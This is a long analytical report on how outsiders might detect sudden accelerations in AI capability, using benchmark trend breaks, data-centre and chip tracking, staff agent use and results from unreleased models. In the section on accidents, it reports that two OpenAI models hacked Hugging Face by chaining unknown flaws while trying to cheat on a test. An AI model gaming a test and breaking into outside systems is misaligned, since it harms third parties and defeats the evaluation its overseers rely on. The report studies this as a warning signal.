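A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the equation's predictions and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for some subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra's general score was 166 when it took the record, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.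 Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering with 167. New training methods tend to produce uneven gains, so it is worth testing the subject indexes for a break as well as the general one.

### Choosing which releases count

Most analyses use only models that set a record when they came out, a simple rule that discards most of the data. Of the roughly 200 models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, only 13 reasoning models and ten others count towards its two trends. GPT-5 Pro counts because it beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, much less than the error in its score. It influences the fitted line as much as o1, which raised the record by six points. Claude Opus 5 fell 0.9 points short of the record in July 2026, so it has no influence.

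Records are also partly luck. Suppose five equally capable models are released together, and each score has an independent error that is within 3 points 90% of the time. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 2 points too high, which is nearly two months of progress at 14 points a year. If more companies start releasing models near the frontier, the record will therefore rise somewhat faster even if capability does not.

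For its comparison of April 2026, Epoch AI selected data in four ways:

- models that set a record on release;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day;
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from each record to the next.

Daily series prevent a burst of releases from having too much weight. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four selections of releases, which is good evidence that the acceleration it found did not come from which releases it chose.

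### Fitting a trend with and without a break

A trend with one break needs two equations, where t is time and τ is the date of the break:

before the break: score = a + bt

after the break: score = a + bt + c + d(t − τ)

Here a is the starting level, b is the old rate of progress, c is the level shift and d is the slope change. If there is no break, c and d are both zero. In Epoch AI's lines for the ECI, b is about 6 points a year, c is 4.7 points and d is about 8 points a year.

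Many tests for a break leave out c, so the two lines have to meet. If the data contain a step, this can date the break too early. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross about seven months before September 2024. A test that requires the lines to meet could therefore date the break to early 2024 even if the whole change happened on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

This may be why Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.352 units per year before that date and 0.689 units per year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. But progress may also have seen a real acceleration before the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several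 points, so the apparent lack of progress before Claude 3 Opus may be an error. Observers cannot tell from public scores which explanation is right.

The table compares several estimates of the 2024 acceleration. METR's estimate comes from a drop in the time horizon's doubling time from about seven months to four.

| Data | Date of break | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' capability scale | April 2024 | 1.95 |
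| ECI, late 2025 | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Time horizon, Epoch AI's estimate | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Time horizon, METR's estimate | 2024 | 1.75 |
| ECI, September 2026, reasoning models against others | September 2024 | 2.3 |

These estimates use many of the same models, so they do not confirm one another as strongly as five independent studies would. They all show progress speeding up in 2024, but their dates for the break differ by up to six months, and the increase in the rate ranges from 40% to 130%. Part of the difference comes from where the old trend starts. Epoch AI's two earlier analyses included models from before 2023, while the latest one starts with GPT-4 and has a lower rate before the break.

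### Checking the fit on later data

A line with a break has more adjustable numbers than a straight line, so it will nearly always fit past scores better, even if the break is only noise. A fairer test is to hide the later scores, fit each line to the earlier ones and see which predicts the hidden scores better.

Epoch AI did this with eight curves. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five steepened smoothly, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to an initial set of results, measured its errors on results from the next six months, then added one more result to the set and repeated the process. For the ECI, the initial set ended in June 2024.

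The pair of separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, an index based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML.

The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. With so little earlier data, a test can easily miss a change in the rate of progress. WeirdML also restricts models in ways that recent training has not focused on, so models may really have made less progress on it.

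The paired lines are also less useful for early detection than their success suggests, because an observer has to know which models are reasoning models, and nobody outside OpenAI could have tested one before September 2024. Epoch AI adds that developers changed several things in the same few months, including how much computing power models use when they answer, so the "reasoning model" label may stand for more than one cause.

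To check how much the ranking depended on particular data, Epoch AI reranked the curves after leaving out single releases or a tenth of the daily data at a time. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures. The test therefore supports the claim that progress sped up, but it can't show whether the rate changed once and then stayed constant or is still rising. A forecast for 2028 would depend heavily on which is true.

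### How soon a test can detect a faster rate

Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how long it takes to detect an acceleration. In the simulations, capability rose steadily and then accelerated, while benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. The researchers generated noisy benchmark scores from these trends and ran a test that used only those scores. The test fitted a line with one bend, estimated the date of the bend, and reported an acceleration if the slope after it exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

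With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected the delay most. On average, detection took 4.1 times as long when noise was four times the normal level as when it was half the normal level. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. If AI begins to speed up research at only one company, the real situation will be closer to the slower case.

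A rough calculation gives a similar delay. If the ECI frontier speeds up from 14 to 28 points a year, it gains an extra 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17 points, each month. Recent record scores have an error of about 3 points in either direction, so the extra gain exceeds the error after 3 ÷ 1.17, or about 2.6 months. The next table gives the delay in months for other rates and errors.

| New rate, in points a year | Error of ±1.5 points | Error of ±3 points | Error of ±6 points |
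|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 56 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

An observer also has to wait for a new model. Between September 2024 and June 2026, records came about 53 days apart on average, so most of the delays below two months in the table are too optimistic. Waiting for releases may also be why, in the simulations, the test detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations barely sooner than a doubling. If the developer releases its models three months after building them, the total delay in detecting a doubled rate is nearly six months. An evaluator who can test internal models avoids the release lag but still faces the noise.

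The test is fast, but it produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran simulations with no acceleration, the test still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further and combining it with other evidence.

Raising the threshold would prevent some false alarms, but the test would then miss more real accelerations. It already misses the acceleration of 2024, whose factor of 1.95 is just below the twofold threshold. The paper describes the method as fairly ad hoc and suggests that established statistical methods for monitoring a series as new data arrive might do better.

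### The record scores of autumn 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data from 1 September, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. If the old trend still held, about one new record in twenty would be that far above it.

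The frontier had also risen unusually fast since June, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. A rise of 11.5 points in five months is about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate of 14. If both scores have independent errors of 3 points, the rate could be from 17 to 38. Even the low end is above the earlier rate, but this calculation exaggerates the evidence because the period was chosen to end with the surprising score. Astra's 169 was within the expected range.

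The scale also changed that autumn, when Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to each possible value of a model's capability. Barry (2026) wrote in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the purpose was to estimate uncertainty better and compare models directly. For instance, Bogaart and colleagues could estimate a 72% probability that Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Such figures help an observer decide whether a record is a real improvement or only a lucky score. Bogaart and colleagues also wrote that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

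An average change of one point is too small to explain Fable 5.2's lead over the trend, but individual scores can change more. Lee gave Astra 166, and Bogaart and colleagues gave it 169. The new method, additional benchmark results or both could have caused that difference. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar increase, its lead over the old trend falls from six points to three, which would be an ordinary result. To check, an observer would have to refit the trend using only scores from the new method.

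Another index gives some support. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks Fable 5.2 first, and it puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Five points on that index are not the same as five on the ECI, so an observer would need to know how fast scores on the index were rising before then to call this a jump. The two indexes also score the same models and may share some benchmarks.

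Bogaart and colleagues rightly point out that Fable 5.2's score is just one data point. If the trend did change, later records should show how. After a level shift of six points, the frontier would return to its old pace and reach about 182 by June 2027. If the rate has doubled since June 2026, it would reach about 190. At the start of January 2027, the two forecasts are only two points apart, at 176 and 178, so a record set over the winter is unlikely to show which is right.

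### When benchmarks reach their ceiling

A jump is easiest to miss when it takes models beyond the hardest questions on a test. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that their hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Even a much stronger model could score only slightly higher on the first and no higher on the second.

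Under Ho and colleagues' equation, benchmark scores quickly become less useful for measuring capability as they approach 100%. With a slope of 1, a model needs 0.04 more units of capability to go from 50% to 51%, but 0.70 more to go from 98% to 99%, about 18 times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change the estimated capability of a very strong model. Some benchmarks contain so many errors that a perfect score is impossible.

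A score of exactly 100% also causes a problem, because the equation would require infinite capability to produce it. A statistician may have to clip the score, or replace it with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, clipping to 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index. If so, the problem will grow as models get more perfect scores, and it will most affect the strongest models, which are the ones that matter for detecting a jump.

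The time horizon has a similar ceiling, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace of late 2026. The same model's 90% interval on the ECI is 3.3 points wide, less than three months of progress. The ECI was better for dating that model's progress because it combined many tests, and the model was still far from the ceiling on some of them.

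The obvious remedy is to write harder benchmarks, but a new benchmark can be placed on the same scale as the old ones only if some models have been tested on both. If every older model scores close to zero on the new benchmark, those scores give little information about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The method works best when new benchmarks are released before the old ones have saturated, so that at least a few models get middling scores on both.

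### Training for the test

Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate the capabilities of such models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If developers always trained for benchmarks to the same extent, scores would be too high but the slope of the trend wouldn't change, whereas a sudden increase in this training would create a false break.

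An observer can compare a model's scores with those that the equation predicts. If a model scores far above its prediction on a few famous benchmarks and below it on obscure or new ones, its developer may have trained it for the famous ones. Or the model may have a real strength in those subjects, as Claude models seem to have in programming. Tests that the developer could not have seen, such as a customer's own work, help tell the two explanations apart.

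Most benchmarks need answers that a computer can check, and tasks with such answers also suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but notes that they are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The 2024 break was a real gain in these subjects, but public scores are therefore poor evidence of how much progress sped up elsewhere.

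High scores do not guarantee that a model does ordinary work well, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Ramez Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks AI's performance on tests differs enough from its performance at work to make the best-known charts of AI progress misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. These figures give the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%.

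Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons to compare them with the companies' internal figures. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A separate estimate for the frontier, based on the ECI data of 1 September, was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the models could complete tasks with 80% reliability only up to about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

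Naam attributes this to benchmark writers favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier. METR recognises this gap too, and Naam credits it with trying to improve its tests. Naam also discusses three replies from critics: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks might be impossible.

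The reply about the ECI has some merit, because small errors in converting points to hours compound. If a doubling of the time horizon now took seven ECI points rather than the original five, converting a 30-point range at the original rate would give a horizon about three times too long. That would explain some, but not most, of a 33-fold gap.

Anthropic, which Naam criticises for its secrecy, has published much less of this kind of data, so its models may well do better on real work than OpenAI's or Google's. But that would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest.

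Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, perhaps because essential information is missing, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth were impossible, it could never reach 80%, however short the tasks were. At a 50% success rate, the same 15% would matter much less, since the model would need to complete only 59% of the rest.

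Naam's objection is convincing about the level of capability, since a time horizon of a week does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. The objection matters less for finding a break in the trend. If benchmark horizons were always 33 times too long, the date of a break and the change in the growth rate would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by a constant does not affect how fast horizons double.

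A widening gap is more serious, because it would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the rate of progress as well as the level. But the internal success rate could also rise slowly because staff give better models harder work. The data cover only four months at one company, and at 14 ECI points a year the frontier gains fewer than five points in that time, which is not much more than the error in a single score.

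## What inputs and by-products reveal before a model is released

A model's public scores appear only when it is released. Long before then, its developer has to find buildings, chips, electricity and staff, and the earliest signs of this show how much computing power the developer will have. Once the model exists, it may also produce results that people outside the company can see before its release. These results are evidence of what the model can do, but the developer usually chooses when they become public.

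### Data centres seen from above

A large AI data centre is very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI follows. Outsiders can therefore see a big increase in computing power coming well before a developer uses it to train a model.

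Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers turn photographs into estimates of computing power. They start with news, company announcements and other databases, which often give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found buildings that looked like Amazon's data centres in Indiana. They tell a data centre from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling units, row of backup generators and electrical substation.

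The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. They then work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and calculate

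number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead)

The server overhead covers memory, networking and other hardware, and is typically a factor of about 1.74. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 57,000 chips that draw one kilowatt each.

Permits provide a check on estimates of a data center's capacity, and sometimes an earlier warning. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American developer normally needs an air quality permit, and many local authorities put the applications online. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

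Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the building with 57,000 chips could easily have 41,000 or 80,000. Its researchers once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size.

The larger gap is in coverage. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Small sites are easy to miss, and permits are harder to find in some countries. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips. Even when the researchers measure a site well, they may not know who uses it, because AI companies often rent computers under secret agreements.

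Anyone can use Epoch AI's estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to clients, so some investors and companies may know more than the public.

Chip sales offer a second way to estimate computing power. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold, so a surge in shipments gives a little warning. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the computing power added worldwide each quarter was doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, had doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next.

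Buyers can hide chip shipments by routing them through a third country, but comparing the two countries' customs records may reveal them. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Epoch AI's economists consider the difference consistent with smuggling but not proof of it, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October. That issue appeared more than a year after the period ended, so this method is more useful for correcting the record than for giving a warning.

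### Why a scale-up is easier to see than an idea

All this evidence helps observers anticipate jumps that come from a large increase in computing power. A developer that wants to train its next model with five times as much computing power needs the chips and somewhere to put them. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills that Anthropic gave to selected partners in spring 2026, may have been such a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd mentions evidence that it cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic had brought some future progress forward and could not keep scaling up at the same rate.

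A new training method may need hardly any extra computing power, and reasoning models began in roughly this way. Suppose a developer with 500 megawatts of IT power tests a new method on 1,000 one-kilowatt chips. Including overhead, the test uses about 1.7 megawatts, or 0.3% of the total, while outside estimates of that total may be off by 40%. Even a perfect estimate would not help much, because the same chips draw similar power whether they run an old method or a new one.

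OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company found early signs that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. Over the next week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved other models onto most of those chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. Someone measuring the electricity going into OpenAI's data centres would have noticed almost nothing, even though the company had sharply cut work on its best model.

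### Money and people

Construction on this scale also leaves financial records. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, which few companies can spend without telling lenders or shareholders. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These commitments are strong evidence of a planned scale-up, but they do not show how much of the computing power will train new models rather than serve customers.

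Before a company files public accounts, outsiders have to rely on leaks. Epoch AI used projections reported by The Information to break down Anthropic's spending in 2025. To estimate how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, Epoch AI combined press reports of the total with its own estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's public models. The cost of a secret model would have been included in the remainder of the budget, where outsiders could not have separated it from the cost of thousands of ordinary experiments.

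Job advertisements and staff moves are cheaper to follow, and anyone with an internet connection can do it. A developer that suddenly recruits chemists or chip designers is probably planning work involving chemistry or chips. But hiring is a poor sign of a jump in capability because a jump could increase or reduce it. A company might hire more researchers to scale up a promising method, or fewer because AI has taken over some of their work. OpenAI reports that attendance at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments fell during 2026 as agents took over that work, and that one team has stopped holding them. Outsiders might see only slightly fewer advertisements for support engineers, which cost cutting could equally explain.

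Staff departures are just as ambiguous. People may leave because they are alarmed, bored, or newly rich from their shares. A whole team moving to the same start-up is more informative than a single resignation, but it suggests only that the team has an idea, which may not work.

### How much researchers use their own models

Staff use of a new model comes closer to measuring its capability than any building does. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices customers pay. These agents are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, up from less than one before June.

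The median stayed at around $150 to $165 a day from June into July, then roughly quadrupled by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guessed that staff had gained access in late July to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. This is plausible, but a higher price could also explain much of the rise. The figures are in dollars, so if staff switched to a model that cost three times as much for the same amount of text, most of the rise would appear even if nobody used agents much more. Better software for running several agents at once could also have contributed.

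An outsider with live access to that chart might have noticed Astra within days. OpenAI published the chart on 6 September, about six weeks after the steep rise began. The company has kept reporting such figures, and its follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, includes an ECI of its own. By then, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports (Udinmwen, 2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that growth rate on lines that allow for sudden changes of pace.

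Agent use has doubled monthly, far faster than any measure of capability has grown, so it can't directly measure research progress. OpenAI makes a similar point about experiments. The number run per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. A sudden change in agent use is more interesting to an outsider than its level, because few things other than a new internal model could change the habits of hundreds of researchers in a few weeks.

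### What Flyorov noticed

Sometimes the clue is something missing, such as published research. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and no new American work on fission. The missing American papers alerted him, and he wrote to Stalin that April.

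The inference was strong because physicists had written about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone. If papers come out independently at an average of *n* per period, the chance of a period with none is e⁻ⁿ. That chance is about 0.005% for a field that averages ten papers every six months, but 37% for a company that averages one, so half a year without a paper from the company means very little.

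Flyorov was right about the secrecy, but the lack of published papers was a poor guide to how far the Americans had got. Physicists in the United States had begun to withhold papers in 1940, largely to keep them from Germany, before their government had a large bomb project. An observer could therefore use the missing papers to date the decision to keep secrets, but not a technical breakthrough.

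In AI, a drop in publications is even weaker evidence of a breakthrough. Leading developers already publish little about their current methods, so there are few papers whose absence would be noticed, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold the rest. They can also publish many papers on safety or older models while withholding the important method. Individual researchers' publication records may be more informative than companies'. If six researchers at the same developer regularly published on one narrow problem and all stopped within a few months without leaving the company, a specialist in that field might reasonably suspect that they had found something.

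If a developer has promised to keep reporting, its silence would also be informative. OpenAI has said it will continue to report on its progress towards automated research. If its next report left out agent use or the internal ECI without explanation, outsiders would have a baseline to compare it with, as Flyorov did.

### Proofs from unreleased models

The most direct evidence of a hidden capability is a result that no public model could have produced. Several candidates appeared in mathematics in November 2026, including the Riemann proof from Anthropic's unreleased research version of Claude. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result shows that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, with a reasonable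 number of additions and multiplications.

The second VP ≠ VNP proof may be more informative than the first. OpenAI either already had it and was holding it back, or produced it very soon after learning that Anthropic had succeeded. Either way, the two companies were close in capability, and OpenAI did not need months to catch up.

It is much less clear how long the developers had been able to do such things. A proof's publication date shows only the latest a model could have found it, because people still have to check it and write it up. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the paper, an internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. The model must therefore have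 had the ability for some time, perhaps weeks, before the paper appeared.

A spectacular proof also does not always require a better model. Suppose a public model has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular proof on each attempt. An outsider who tries 20 times has a 2% chance of finding it, while a developer that runs 5,000 attempts and checks them all by computer has a 99.3% chance. The outsider would conclude that the developer had a far stronger model, when it had only made far more attempts. This explanation becomes less likely when successes accumulate on very different problems, as they did that autumn, and it does not apply if the developer confirms that the model is unreleased.

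The developers also chose which results to publish and when. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, has good reason to announce a proof of a famous theorem but no reason to list the problems its model failed to solve. Outsiders also would not notice if it withheld a proof, since nobody expects a 150-year-old problem to be solved in any particular month.

### The cryptography statement

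On 5 December 2026, the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

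Readers of the statement could learn that two developers had models capable of new and dangerous cryptographic research, but they could not check how dangerous it was. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This confirmation makes the claim far more credible than an ordinary company announcement.

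The companies again told the American government before the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The delay was therefore at least three days, and probably much longer, because both companies had to confirm their results and brief officials. An attentive outsider could have seen the agency's warning and wondered what had prompted it, but progress in quantum computing would have been as natural a guess as AI, because nothing in an instruction to change standards points to AI.

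Accidents are harder for a developer to time. If a model breaks into another company's systems, that company can find traces in its own records and publish them whether or not the developer is ready. In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The models had chained together at least three previously unknown security flaws. Epoch AI notes that experts and benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack, so outsiders learned more from the incident about OpenAI's unreleased models than about AI hacking in general.

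### Counting software flaws

Some by-products come from so many organisations that no developer could control them. When AI gets better at finding software flaws, the companies that use it report more flaws to a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published each month. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. The count was around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

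Anthropic's partners had the model by late March, so in principle the register could have exposed it before the announcement. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which covers every organisation that reports flaws, serious flaws rose from 1,905 in February to 2,926 in March, a record and an increase of 54%. But the count had also risen by 79% between November and December 2025 before drifting back down, and it fell to 2,561 in April. Nobody could have inferred Mythos's existence from the March figure. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* also shows that reports from twenty major vendors were already climbing in February, before the partners had the model.

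The later increase is much too large to be noise. Across all organisations, the monthly count reached 8,492 in October and was 7,995 in November. The cause is less clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

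The same analysis did find a clear jump in a different skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The register does not measure that skill, and its public count rose sharply even though the ability it does reflect may have improved only modestly.

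Counts of published flaws will also keep rising after the models stop improving. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of repairs for only 629. Many of the others may not appear in the register until much later, when an observer could easily credit them to a newer model.

Harm to the public is an even later sign, and the evidence for it conflicts. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list, includes 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. But Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected.

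Both could be right. The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up, and people were looking much harder for AI in 2026. A poll avoids that problem but misses small changes. If two polls of 1,000 people each found that about 10% had suffered an incident, a real increase of two and a half percentage points could still be mistaken for chance variation.

### Revenue

Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, since customers pay only for what they find useful. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd suggests that growth accelerated because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

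Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd proposed watching what happened once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. By October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, against OpenAI's $40 billion, according to Stewart. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but only 47% higher than in the second quarter, according to Fortune. At that quarterly pace, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, much closer to OpenAI's usual growth than to Anthropic's. Over the same months, the best public scores were rising unusually fast. Revenue alone cannot show why the two trends differed. Either the scores overstated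 the acceleration, or revenue was lagging behind capability because customers take time to adopt new models and Anthropic lacked the computers to serve them.

Chip rental prices have a similar weakness. They normally fall by about 30% a year, but Todd noted that they rose 30% in four months in early 2026. More capable AI would make each chip worth more, but so would a chip shortage or a single popular product.

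### How the signals compare

In the table, lead time means how long before a public release the signal could reach an outsider, unless an entry gives another reference point. A dagger (†) marks entries based on judgement rather than a measurement or a reported fact.

| Signal | Who can see it | Lead time | Reliability as a sign of a jump | Ease of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Anyone | 1 to 3.6 years before the site operates | Good for scale-ups, poor for new methods† | Hard† |
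| Chip shipments | Anyone, through estimates | About 3 months before the chips are in use† | Fair for scale-ups† | Fairly hard† |
| Spending | Anyone, once in public accounts or the press | Months† | Fair for scale-ups† | Hard for listed companies, easier for others† |
| Hiring and departures | Anyone | Months, if any† | Low† | Fairly easy† |
| Staff use of agents | Staff, then the public if the developer publishes | Weeks if reported live, little or none in 2026† | Fair† | Easy† |
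| Missing papers | Specialists in the field | Unknown | Low† | Easy† |
| Proofs | Anyone, once published | Weeks or months† | High† | Easy† |
| Cryptographic findings | Governments, then the public | Weeks or months† | High, if a government confirms them† | Easy† |
| Accidents outside the company | The victim, then the public | Weeks† | High† | Hard once the victim notices† |
| Counts of software flaws | Anyone | At most weeks before the Mythos announcement | Low† | Hard† |
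| Revenue and chip prices | Anyone | Usually none† | Low† | Hard for listed companies† |

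## What evaluators with inside access and disclosure rules add

Outsiders see many of the signs that appear before a release only because the developer publishes them. An evaluator with inside access can ask for more, including the scores of unreleased models and the dates when staff first used them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026, is the best example so far of what such access adds.

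### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

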